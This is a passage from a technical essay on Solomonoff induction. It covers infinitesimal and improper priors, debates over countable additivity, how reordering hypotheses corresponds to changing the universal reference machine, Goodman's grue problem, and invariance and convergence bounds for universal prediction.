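The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten reject de Finetti's zeros for a different reason. They want the probability of a set of tickets to be the sum of the probabilities of the tickets in it, and no number of zeros adds up to 1. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) points out that a fair lottery of this kind needs a number system that includes infinitesimals.

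Equal infinitesimal probabilities break countable additivity, as the MIT notes show. Suppose that adding the infinitesimal $\varepsilon$ once for every whole number gave 1. The odd tickets alone would then total 1, because there is one odd number for every whole number. The even tickets would also total 1, so the whole lottery would have probability 2. The theory therefore needs a hyperfinite sum, which treats the list of tickets as if it had a definite infinite length $\alpha$. Each ticket has probability $1/\alpha$, and the sum over the even tickets has about half as many terms as the full sum.

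A mathematical object called an ultrafilter makes this precise. Each set of tickets has a sequence of counts, which gives the number of its members among the first 1, 2, 3, ... tickets. The sequence for the even numbers is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, ..., and the sequence for the whole list is 1, 2, 3, 4, .... The ultrafilter classifies every set of positions in these sequences as large or small, so that exactly one of any set and its complement is large, any set that contains a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and no finite set is large. Two sequences represent the same infinite number if they agree on a large set of positions.

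The even-numbered positions may be large or small, and the conditions above allow either. If they are large, $\alpha$ is an even number and the even tickets have probability exactly 1/2. If the odd-numbered positions are large instead, the even tickets have probability

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

The difference is infinitesimal, but it is much larger if the construction starts from the list with two odd numbers before each even one, which gives the even tickets a probability infinitely close to 1/3. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers have a more general theory that replaces the first $n$ tickets with arbitrary finite collections of tickets, so it needs no explicit order. But its ultrafilter must still determine which finite collections matter. Depending on the choice of ultrafilter, even tickets can make up half of those collections or a third. The usual proof that suitable ultrafilters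 exist relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't produce an example, so the theory replaces an explicit list with an object that nobody can specify completely.

Infinitesimals don't satisfy Norton's condition either. Some relabelling turns the set 2, 4, 6, ... into the set 4, 6, 8, ..., which has one ticket fewer and so a slightly lower probability. Infinitesimals also barely change Dubins's example, as Howson notes, citing earlier work by Pruss. If the number is 7, proposition A ends up with probability $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+1/128)$, which is infinitesimal rather than zero.

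### Improper priors

Statisticians often treat infinitely many possibilities equally by giving each one a weight of 1 and accepting an infinite total. Such a prior is called improper. Its weights aren't probabilities, but their ratios are meaningful, and Bayes' rule uses only ratios.

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown whole number, positive or negative. It is correct half the time, one too high a quarter of the time and one too low a quarter of the time. If every whole number starts with weight 1, a reading of 50 leaves 49 with weight 1/4, 50 with weight 1/2 and 51 with weight 1/4. These add up to 1, so a single measurement has turned the improper prior into ordinary probabilities.

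This works because the probabilities that the different hypotheses give to the reading have a finite sum. For the computable hypotheses, the sum is always infinite, because infinitely many computable sequences begin with any finite string of observed bits, and each gives that string probability 1. The total weight therefore remains infinite after any finite amount of data.

Bartha's own solution is much like an improper prior. He suggests that a person can consider it fair to swap a bet on one ticket for a bet on another without naming a fair price for either. Since all tickets must have the same price, any positive price is too high, and a price of zero is too low because a free ticket might win. "Equally likely" then has a clear meaning in terms of betting, and the Dutch book against de Finetti doesn't work because there are no individual prices to add up. The person may still price a bet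 on an even number at 1/2, but the exchange rates between single tickets don't determine that price.

### What equal weights do to learning

A scientist who gives all hypotheses equal weight can rule some out, but can't confirm any of the rest while infinitely many fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule keeps the weights of these hypotheses equal, so each has a zero or infinitesimal probability, however much data there are. With an improper prior, they have no probabilities at all.

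A simple family of hypotheses shows how odd the resulting beliefs can be. It contains "every bit is 1" and, for each $N$, "the first $N$ bits are 1 and all the rest are 0". After a million 1s, the hypotheses that still fit the data are "every bit is 1" and those with $N$ of at least a million. Only one of these predicts that the next bit is 0, so the predictor is certain, or infinitely close to certain, that the next bit will be 1, and likewise that the next billion bits will all be 1. Yet "every bit is 1" has zero or infinitesimal probability, so the predictor is just as sure that a 0 will come eventually. Wrinch and Jeffreys introduced their Simplicity Postulate to avoid this result.

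The guarantee on log loss disappears too, because the bound of $-\log_2 w_n$ bits is infinite if $w_n$ is zero or infinitesimal.

A prior can lack countable additivity and still provide that guarantee. The dominance bound behind it needs only finite additivity, because the data can't be less probable than the data and hypothesis $n$ together. For example, a prior that puts half its probability into weights of $2^{-n}$ and the other half into de Finetti's lottery isn't countably additive. It still gives each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-(n+1)}$, so its bound on log loss is only one bit worse than under the halving weights alone. Learning the true hypothesis requires giving it a positive real weight, and finite additivity is enough to prevent all the hypotheses on an infinite list from having the same positive real weight.

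### Is countable additivity an innocent axiom?

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks countable additivity deserves far more scrutiny than it usually gets. As Bartha reports his argument, the axiom biases people about when a universal claim will fail. If "every bit is 1" is false, there is a first 0 somewhere. Countable additivity requires the probabilities of its possible positions to add up to 1, so some finite initial stretch of the sequence has a 99 per cent probability of containing it, which leaves 1 per cent for the infinite remainder. The axiom requires this even if a person has no reason to expect the exception so early.

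Kelly and Cory Juhl applied the point to a familiar defence of Bayesian methods, that people who update by Bayes' rule will almost surely reach the truth if they don't start by giving it probability zero. *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (Juhl and Kelly 1994) describes a coherent agent that never finds the truth about a simple universal hypothesis in uncountably many possible worlds. A trivial method, such as accepting the hypothesis until the data refute it, would succeed in all of those worlds. The agent still reaches the truth "almost surely" because its prior gives the worlds where it fails a total probability of zero, and even this guarantee requires countable additivity. The objection has less force against the bound on log loss, which holds on every individual sequence without setting any aside as improbable.

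Some convergence results also survive without countable additivity. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that shared evidence makes it almost certain that a group of Bayesians will come to agree on the truth. Savage's version requires only finite additivity, though some stronger versions require more. Savage left countable additivity out of his theory of subjective probability, but *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism* (Liu, 2020) finds his reason inconclusive.

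Howson wanted to rule out de Finetti's lottery without assuming countable additivity. He proposed a weaker rule, under which if each proposition in a countable list has probability 1, so does the claim that all of them are true. This extends the old idea that valid deduction carries certainty from premises to conclusions, so that it also covers infinite lists. In de Finetti's lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on all have probability 1. By Howson's rule, it is then certain that every ticket loses. But one ticket has to win, so the lottery is inconsistent. Howson had earlier blamed Dubins's example on updating by Bayes' rule, but he came to see that as a strategy of despair. He left open whether to adopt full countable additivity as well.

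De Finetti's defenders can reply that Howson's rule assumes what they deny, namely that countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. Their lottery is a counterexample to that. The rule also doesn't apply to infinitesimal weights, since "ticket 1 loses" then has a probability just below 1. Against such weights, Howson has to rely on the fact that they nearly reproduce Dubins's example.

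Bartha takes a middle position, holding that de Finetti's lottery is a genuine exception to countable additivity but that philosophers can identify such exceptions and separate them from ordinary uses of probability in science. It is debatable whether the list of computable hypotheses is one of these exceptions. Lottery tickets differ only in their labels, while hypotheses differ in their predictions and in the length of the programs they need. Someone who thinks those differences matter has no reason to want equal weights. Anyone who does want equal weights must still find an order, or an ultrafilter, before predicting the next bit.

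## Why does reordering the hypotheses amount to changing the machine?

Any computable reordering of the hypotheses turns the prior of one universal machine into the prior of another. Conversely, changing the machine only changes the weights on a fixed list of hypotheses, so choosing a reference machine is the same as choosing a prior over that list.

Both claims depend on the theorem of Wood and colleagues that coin tosses and mixtures define exactly the same class of priors. Earlier authors had proved only that priors of the two kinds agree to within a constant factor. That result is too weak here, because any two universal priors agree to within a constant factor, however they order the hypotheses.

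### From a machine to weights

Take a universal machine $U$ with its list of machines $T_1,T_2,T_3,\dots$ and its code words $I(i)$. Every program that makes $U$ write anything consists of a code word $I(i)$ followed by an input $p$ for machine $T_i$. No code word is the beginning of another, so there is only one place to split the program. Coin tosses produce the whole program with probability $2^{-\ell(I(i))}\cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$. Grouping the programs by code word gives

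$$M_U(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\nu_i(x).$$

The inner sum, over minimal programs as before, is the semimeasure $\nu_i$ that $T_i$ produces from coin tosses.

The result is a universal mixture in which entry $i$ has weight $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$. The weights are positive and computable, and by Kraft's inequality they add up to at most 1. Since the list contains every monotone machine, the mixture contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. (The equation excludes the empty string, to which $M_U$ gives probability 1 and a universal mixture always gives less.) The prior depends only on the length of each machine's code word, so swapping two code words of equal length doesn't change it.

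### From weights to a machine

The proof in the other direction starts from a universal mixture $\xi$ with weights $w_i$ and constructs a machine whose prior is $\xi$. If every weight were a known power of 1/2, it would be enough to find code words of the right lengths. But weights can take other values, such as 1/3, and it may only be possible to approximate them from below.

Giving an entry several code words avoids both difficulties. We approximate all the weights in parallel, rounding each estimate down to finitely many binary places. Whenever the estimate for entry $i$ rises, we write the increase as a sum of terms $2^{-k}$ and request a $k$-bit code word for each term. If the estimate goes from 0 to 1/4 and then to 3/8, we request a two-bit code word and later a three-bit one. A weight of 1/3 equals $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots$, so it leads to infinitely many requests, for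 code words of 2, 4, 6 and more bits.

These requests arrive one at a time, and the procedure must assign a code word to each before the next arrives. Suppose the requests are for 2 bits, 2 bits and 1 bit, which together reach the limit of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12=1$. If the procedure assigns 00 and 10 to the first two, no one-bit word is left, since 0 is the beginning of 00 and 1 is the beginning of 10. The Kraft-Chaitin theorem, which *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) states for sequences of requests like these, guarantees that some procedure avoids this problem. If the sequence of requested lengths $k_1,k_2,\dots$ is computable and the numbers $2^{-k_i}$ add up to at most 1, a computation can supply code words of exactly those lengths, none of which is the beginning of another.

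*Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) spells out the procedure:

- Keep a stock of free strings, which at the start contains only the empty string.
- For a request of $k$ bits, take the longest free string that has at most $k$ bits, and add zeros until it has $k$.
- Return the unused branches to the stock. Extending $s$ to $s00$, for example, leaves $s1$ and $s01$ free.

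For the requests 2, 2 and 1, this gives 00, then 01, then 1.

The procedure can always fill a request, because the free strings always have different lengths. When it fills a request for $k$ bits, the branches it returns to the stock are longer than the string it took and have at most $k$ bits, and the stock had no other strings in that range. If every free string were longer than $k$ bits when such a request arrived, their combined share of all possible inputs would be less than $2^{-k-1}+2^{-k-2}+\dots=2^{-k}$. That is impossible, because the requests stay within the budget and so at least $2^{-k}$ must still be free.

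The new machine $U$ reads its input while it runs this procedure. Once the bits it has read form a code word for entry $i$, it behaves as $T_i$, a machine that produces $\nu_i$, on the rest of the input. Input that matches no code word produces no output. If the code words for entry $i$ have lengths $k_{i1},k_{i2},\dots$, then

$$M_U(x)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j 2^{-k_{ij}}\Big)\nu_i(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)=\xi(x).$$

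We still have to show that $U$ is universal. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed a gap here that Wood and colleagues had overlooked. The list contains every semimeasure, but many different machines produce the same semimeasure, so picking one machine per entry might leave some machines out. To close the gap, note that the prior of any universal machine $V$ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is on the list, and $V$ can serve as the machine for that entry. $U$ can then imitate every machine by first imitating $V$.

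### What a reordering does to the machine

A permutation of the list is a rule $f$ that sends each entry $i$ to an entry $f(i)$ and uses every entry exactly once. Reordering a prior gives entry $i$ the weight that entry $f(i)$ used to have. The new weights are positive and have the same total. If $f$ is computable, they are also lower semicomputable, because we can calculate $f(i)$ and then approximate $w_{f(i)}$ from below. So the reordered prior is another universal mixture, and by the second half of the theorem it is the prior of some universal machine.

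If each weight comes from a single code word, that machine is easy to write down:

$$U'(I(f(i))\,p)=T_i(p).$$

It reads the same code words as $U$ but uses a different table to look up what they mean.

For the converse, Sterkenburg uses a classical result about acceptable lists, which come from ordinary ways of numbering all Turing machines. Any two of these lists differ only by a computable permutation. A theorist can therefore fix one list and express every universal prior as a set of weights on it. Changing the machine changes those weights, and may change how fast they decrease as well as their order.

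### An example with three code words

Suppose a universal machine has the following first three code words:

- 0 makes it print zeros forever.
- 10 makes it print four zeros and then ones forever.
- 110 makes it copy the rest of its input, so that it produces coin flips.

All its other code words begin with 111, and the calculation ignores them for now.

The first two hypotheses both give the string 0000 probability 1, and the coin gives it 1/16. The string's probability under the prior is therefore

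$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac{97}{128}\approx 0.758.$$

Only the first hypothesis and the coin allow a fifth zero, so 00000 has probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac1{32}\approx 0.504$. Dividing this by the probability of 0000 gives the chance that another 0 follows 0000, about 0.665.

Swapping the first two code words makes 0 stand for "four zeros and then ones" and 10 stand for "zeros forever". The probability of 0000 stays the same, but the probability of 00000 falls to about 0.254.

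| | Original codes | First two codes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "zeros forever" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Weight of "four zeros, then ones" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Weight of the coin | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Chance of a 0 after 0000 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Chance of a 0 after 00000 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

One predictor expects a 0 after 0000 and the other expects a 1, with equal confidence. Both have seen the same four bits, use Bayes' rule, and give shorter programs more weight. A fifth zero rules out the hypothesis "four zeros, then ones", after which the two predictors almost agree.

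Any number of zeros would work in place of four. For example, another machine could use the code word 10 for "a million zeros, then ones". After a million zeros, one of the two predictors, original or swapped, would give another 0 a probability of about 2/3, and the other would give it about 1/3.

The neglected code words make up the last eighth of the inputs. They can include every monotone machine, each with 111 in front of its code word, and this makes the reference machine universal. They also change the figures somewhat. Whatever they contribute, the chance of a 0 after 0000 lies between 0.57 and 0.71 with the original codes and between 0.29 and 0.43 with the swapped ones, so the predictions still disagree. The later agreement is less certain. If everything in the last eighth predicted five zeros followed by a 1, the last row of the table would read 0.798 and 0.665.

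### Grue and the gruesome machine

The example is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls something grue if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not yet been observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

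Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler idea than "grue" depends on which words a language takes as primitive. "Green" seems simpler when "grue" is defined in terms of green, blue and a time.

The same symmetry holds for machines. If we modify any universal machine so that it flips every output bit from the fifth onwards as a final step, the result is still universal. A program can flip those bits in advance so that the final step restores them, which means the new machine can still simulate every other machine. The program that printed only zeros and the program that printed four zeros followed by ones swap outputs, while the distribution of fair coin flips is unchanged. For the three hypotheses in the example, this has the same effect as exchanging the first two code words. Someone who describes sequences in the flipped encoding would call 00001111... uniform and say that 00000000...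 changes after the fourth bit.

Neth calls a universal machine "gruesome" if it makes a string of zeros followed by ones simpler than a string of zeros alone. He uses Python to illustrate the natural view that all zeros is simpler. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a second loop. But if a language had a built-in command for ten zeros followed by ones, the all-zeros program might be longer. Neth concludes that, unless there is a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's framework gives no reason to expect another 0 after a run of zeros. Defenders reply that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate, but this does not explain why anyone should prefer the natural machine's predictions before then.

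### Reorderings that no machine can follow

The equivalence covers only computable reorderings. Suppose an uncomputable permutation $f$ reorders the weights $2^{-1},2^{-2},2^{-3},\dots$, so that hypothesis $i$ gets weight $2^{-f(i)}$. The new weights can't be lower semicomputable. If they were, we could approximate them all from below until the estimates added up to nearly 1. Since the true weights add up to exactly 1, each estimate would then be close to its true weight. With enough precision, only one power of 1/2 would fit, and we could compute $f(i)$ from it, contradicting the assumption that $f$ is uncomputable.

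Most such reorderings lead to priors that no Turing machine has. Suppose we choose infinitely many pairs of entries, where each entry predicts a different sequence with certainty, and give the two entries in each pair unequal weights. For each pair, we can either swap the weights or leave them alone. These choices produce uncountably many different priors, but there are only countably many Turing machines.

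*Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (2016) notes that the Kraft-Chaitin theorem also holds relative to any oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computation can answer. By the same construction, a machine with an oracle for $f$ could read the reordered code. But it could do things no Turing machine can, and its prior would usually not be lower semicomputable.

Excluding noncomputable reorderings matters little to a theorist who accepts the universal prior's restriction to what computation can approximate. The computable reorderings can still put any chosen hypothesis first, or move any finite number of hypotheses as far down the list as one likes.

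### One hypothesis, many entries

A reordering moves individual entries, and each hypothesis has infinitely many. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) shows this by stacking one universal machine on another. If $V$ is a universal machine on $U$'s list, then $U$'s code word for $V$, followed by $V$'s code word for some machine $T$, is another prefix that makes $U$ behave as $T$. The list contains infinitely many universal machines, so there are infinitely many such prefixes. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the sum of the weights of all its entries. Swapping two entries changes two of the terms, so making a hypothesis improbable requires moving every entry that gives it substantial weight.

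So the weight of a single entry can be misleading, and a reordering may not change the prior at all. If it only moves weights among entries for the same hypothesis, the sum for that hypothesis stays the same, even if the reordering is uncomputable.

The same universal prior can also be written with different weights on the same list. A universal mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the list contains entries that are mixtures of everything on it. We can divide the weight of such an entry among the components of its mixture, in proportion to their weights there, without changing the prior. Sterkenburg uses this to prove that every universal prior can be written, on any acceptable list, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. He also shows that every universal prior can be written with weights that dominate all other lower semicomputable weights. Hutter had argued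 that a mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$ is optimal because its weights have this property. Since every universal prior can be given such weights, Sterkenburg considers this optimality meaningless.

A prior also doesn't determine its machine. According to the same paper, every universal prior is also the prior of some machine that isn't universal, even in the weak sense of matching every other machine's program lengths to within a constant. Two people may therefore make identical predictions while disagreeing by arbitrarily large amounts about how long the shortest programs are.

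### Kinds of universality

A computable reordering of the hypotheses changes complexities by at most a constant, but changing the encoding of a machine's programs can change them by an unbounded amount. Suppose a machine $D$ reads its input in pairs of bits, accepts only 00 and 11, and passes them to $U$ as 0 and 1. $D$ can compute everything that $U$ can, but its programs are twice as long, so $K_D(x)=2K_U(x)$ for every string $x$. The difference is $K_U(x)$, which grows without limit.

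The doubling also stops the prior from dominating the fair coin. Two coin tosses agree only half the time, so half the remaining probability is lost with every pair of bits. $D$ gives a patternless string of $n$ bits a probability of roughly $4^{-n}$, while a fair coin gives it $2^{-n}$. The log loss of $D$'s prior on such data therefore exceeds the fair coin's by about one bit per toss, with no upper limit on the total. No reordering can have this effect, because every entry keeps a positive weight.

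Whether $D$ counts as universal depends on the definition. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) calls a machine universal if a computation can translate every other machine's programs into programs for it, and $D$ meets this definition. However, $D$ is not effectively optimal, because that also requires a limit on how much the translation lengthens programs.

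In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) compare two other requirements. Solomonoff asked in 1964 for a fixed string of "translation instructions" that can be put in front of any program written for the other machine. This is called universality by adjunction, and defining a universal machine by code words is a form of it. Kolmogorov asked only for optimality, which means that no other machine's complexities are smaller by more than a constant.

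Universality by adjunction implies optimality, but an optimal machine need not be universal by adjunction. A counterexample can be built from a universal machine by putting 1 or 01 in front of each program, whichever makes the total length even. The new machine accepts only even-length programs. It needs at most two extra bits per program, so it is optimal. But no fixed string can serve as its translation instructions, because putting the same string in front of odd-length and even-length programs can't make both total lengths even.

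Textbooks disagree about which requirement to adopt. As Bauwens and colleagues report, Li and Vitányi define complexity by optimality, while Downey and Hirschfeldt require adjunction. The difference does not matter for complexity itself, since for every optimal machine there is a machine universal by adjunction that gives every string exactly the same complexity. The proof reuses programs that begin with $d$ zeros. Each has a shorter description, made up of the number $d$ and the remaining bits, so if $d$ is large enough, none of them is the shortest program for any string. They can therefore all be made to imitate a universal machine without changing any string's complexity.

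For priors, the difference is real. Wood and colleagues proved, in their Theorem 16, that some lower semicomputable priors dominate every hypothesis on the list and yet are not universal mixtures. The reason is that a universal mixture must lose some probability after every string. A universal machine can run any program $p$ until it has written $n$ bits and then stop. To make it do so, one puts a fixed instruction and a code for the number $n$ in front of $p$. So among the inputs that make the machine write a given string $x$ of $n$ bits, a certain share makes it write $x$ and nothing more:

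$$M(x)-M(x0)-M(x1)\;\ge\; c\,2^{-K(n)}\,M(x),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the machine.

Take any dominant prior, halve all its values, and then set the probability of the empty string to 1 and the probabilities of the one-bit strings "0" and "1" to 1/2 each. The new prior is nowhere less than half the old one, so it is still dominant. But its probabilities for "0" and "1" add up to its probability for the empty string, and the inequality shows that this can't happen in a universal mixture. As Young explains, a machine with this prior always prints a first bit, so it can't simulate a machine that prints nothing.

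A computable reordering of a universal mixture always gives another universal mixture, so it can't produce one of these priors. These priors are no worse as predictors in any known respect. The convergence proofs require only dominance, and Wood and colleagues left open whether universal mixtures have any further property that helps prediction. The equivalence between orders and machines therefore holds within the class of universal mixtures, but whether a prior belongs to that class doesn't seem to matter for learning.

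### Replacing the coin

The probabilities $2^{-n}$ come from the fair coin that supplies the machine's input. In the three-code example, we can produce the swap by changing the probabilities of the input bits instead of changing the machine. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 3/4, the second bit is 0 with probability 2/3 if the first is 1, and all other bits are fair. Then the code word 0 has probability 1/4, 10 has probability $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$, and 110 still has probability 1/8. The longer of the first two programs is now more probable, and the predictions are the same as those of the swapped machine with a fair coin.

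Sterkenburg proved that this exchange is always possible. If the input bits come from any computable measure that is continuous, meaning that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, universal machines produce exactly the same set of priors as they do with a fair coin. The only other condition is that the measure must give every code word a positive probability, since a machine whose code word had probability zero would drop out of the mixture.

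One half of the proof shows that a universal machine with an unfair source still has a universal mixture as its prior. The code words still supply the weights, but the bits after a code word may no longer be fair, so machine $T_i$ may produce a different semimeasure than it would with a fair coin, and some semimeasures might be missing from the mixture. Sterkenburg rules this out with Kleene's recursion theorem, by which any computable way of transforming programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. For any semimeasure $\nu$ and any code word, one can compute a machine that produces $\nu$ from the bits following that code word. By the recursion theorem, some code word's own machine already does this, so $\nu$ is in the mixture.

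The other half of the proof shows that the unfair source can produce every universal prior. It follows the earlier construction, with the source's own probabilities in place of powers of 1/2. This step requires the source to be continuous. If the source produced an endless run of 1s with probability 1/2, no choice of code words could divide up that probability. With a continuous source, long enough strings have arbitrarily small probabilities, so sums of those probabilities can approximate any weight.

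Solomonoff gave two reasons for his prior, and both refer to the fair coin. All inputs of a given length are equally probable, which he took to express the absence of any reason to prefer one to another. Shorter inputs are more probable, which he connected with Occam's razor. Only the fair coin gives all strings of equal length the same probability, but any other continuous computable source yields the same class of priors. Sterkenburg therefore argues that these features belong to one way of describing the priors, not to the priors themselves. The theorem undermines the two justifications to the extent that they depend on the coin.

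Every universal prior is the prior of some universal machine fed with fair coin tosses, and on that machine shorter code words have larger weights. A defender can cite this fact, but it also holds for the priors of gruesome machines, because the Kraft-Chaitin construction sets the code lengths to fit the weights. Whatever someone considers probable gets a short program on a machine built for the purpose. Sterkenburg makes the general point in *Solomonoff Induction* that "simple" is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution.

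"Prefer short programs" is a definite rule when the machine is fixed and the coin is fair, and it distinguishes between the two predictors in the example as soon as they have seen four zeros. If the machine is left open, the rule permits either prediction. Its only requirement then, beyond what the counting argument imposes on every prior, is that the weights be lower semicomputable.

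## How quickly does evidence remove the difference between two machines?

Changing the reference machine changes a predictor's total log loss by a limited number of bits, however long the data run. The limit is the length of an interpreter, the prefix that makes one machine imitate the other. The average difference per observation therefore shrinks towards zero. How quickly it shrinks depends on the interpreter's length, which has no general upper limit, and on how much information each observation provides.

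### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. $V$ is one of the machines on $U$'s list, so some prefix $I_V$ makes $U$ behave as $V$, with $U(I_V\,p)=V(p)$ for every program $p$. Write $c_{UV}$ for the length in bits of the shortest such prefix. The invariance theorem states that, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}.$$

To prove it, we put $I_V$ in front of the shortest program that makes $V$ produce $x$. This gives a program of $K_V(x)+c_{UV}$ bits that makes $U$ produce $x$, so $K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}$. Exchanging the machines gives $K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+c_{VU}$. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, however long $x$ is.

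A difference bounded by a constant can still reverse a comparison. If both interpreters are 1,000 bits long, two strings with complexities 200 and 900 on $V$ may rank in the opposite order on $U$. The theorem guarantees the same order on both machines only if the strings' complexities on one machine differ by more than 2,000 bits.

The theorem also gives a minimum length for some interpreters. For any string $x$, some universal machine has $x$ built in, like the earlier decoder with its novel, and outputs it from a one-bit program. $U$'s interpreter for that machine must therefore be at least $K_U(x)-1$ bits long. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that if a program is written in a language with $x$ built in, compiling it to a computer's native assembly language produces code that contains the whole string.

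### The same bound for predictions

Coin tosses on $U$'s input tape begin with $I_V$ with probability $2^{-c_{UV}}$, and from then on $U$ behaves as $V$. Therefore

$$M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c_{UV}}\,M_V(x).$$

The probabilities that a predictor gives to successive bits multiply together to $M(x)$, because each one is the ratio of two neighbouring values and everything in between cancels. Its total log loss on $x$ is therefore $-\log_2 M(x)$. If $L_U$ and $L_V$ are the two predictors' total losses, taking logarithms gives

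$$L_U(x)\le L_V(x)+c_{UV}.$$

This is the earlier bound for mixtures, applied to $V$'s prior, which has a weight of at least $2^{-c_{UV}}$ in $U$'s mixture. Sterkenburg calls this guarantee optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, which means convergence to the truth and requires the truth to be on the list. Optimality compares the predictor with a competitor on each individual sequence and assumes nothing about where the sequence came from.

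In the example with three code words, swapping the first two at most halves any weight, so the two predictors' total losses never differ by more than one bit. On the fifth zero alone, one predictor loses 0.59 bits and the other 1.58, which is nearly the maximum difference.

After $n$ observations, the average losses differ by at most $c/n$, where $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, the difference is at most one bit per observation after 1,000 observations and at most a thousandth of a bit after a million.

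### Sequences that follow a definite rule

If a program of $\ell$ bits makes $U$ write the sequence forever, then $M_U$ gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, so its total log loss can't exceed $\ell$ bits. Suppose we always predict the bit to which $M_U$ gives the higher probability. Whenever we are wrong, $M_U$ gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. So we make at most $\ell$ wrong predictions over the whole infinite sequence.

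A related bound adds up the probability that the predictor fails to give to the correct bit. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $1-a\le-\ln a$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\le \ell\,\ln 2\approx 0.69\,\ell,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before bit number $t$. If the sequence has an $\ell$-bit program on $V$ instead, it has one of at most $\ell+c_{UV}$ bits on $U$. Changing the machine therefore allows at most $c_{UV}$ more wrong predictions.

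Neither bound limits when the errors occur. A program for "a million zeros, then ones" is short on most familiar machines, and a predictor that has learned to expect zeros will be wrong when the ones begin, after a million correct predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter point out, however, that $1-M_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of the times $t$.

After $n$ ones in a row, the probability that $M_U$ gives to a zero is within a constant factor of $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. A million has a short description and 982,093 does not, so the predictor gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers mark real changes more often than others do, and they add that uncertainty about the exact count would smooth out the peaks in probability. But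 which numbers are simple depends on the machine, so two predictors that have both learned "every bit is 1" will have peaks at different values of $n$, though the peaks on each machine have a finite sum.

### Random sources

When the data come from a random source, even a predictor that knows the source makes errors, so the useful comparison is between the predicted and the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved the main result in 1978. As Hutter restates it in his 2005 paper, if a computable measure $\mu$ generates the bits, then

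$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+O(1).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The factor $\tfrac12\ln 2$ is about 0.347. Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound as $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, without the half, because they add the errors for every possible symbol instead of counting only the error for 0.

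The proof converts log loss into squared error. Suppose a bit is 0 with probability $p$ and the predictor gives 0 the probability $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, the predictor's expected log loss, measured with natural logarithms, exceeds that of a predictor who knows $p$ by at least $2(p-q)^2$. If $M(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every $x$, dominance limits the total expected excess to $\ln(1/w)$, so the total expected squared error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$. Changing the machine can reduce $w$ by a factor of at most $2^{c}$, which adds at most $0.347\,c$ to the bound.

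Suppose $w=2^{-1000}$. The total expected squared error is then at most 347. Each time the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more, it adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so this happens at most 34,700 times on average, out of infinitely many predictions.

An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors tend to zero. This happens with $\mu$-probability 1, meaning that $\mu$ assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which the predictions fail to approach its own. For example, if a fair coin came up heads forever, a universal predictor would become confident of heads while the true probability stayed at 1/2. This is consistent with the theorem because that sequence has probability zero.

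Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also quantifies how fast the predictions converge. If the expected squared errors add up to at most $s$, the probability that the squared error exceeds $\varepsilon$ more than $s/(\varepsilon\delta)$ times is at most $\delta$. With $s=347$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the predictor will be off by more than 0.1 at most about 693,000 times. Hutter also cites a sharper result for a similar measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. The probability that the total of these distances exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by 20 or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

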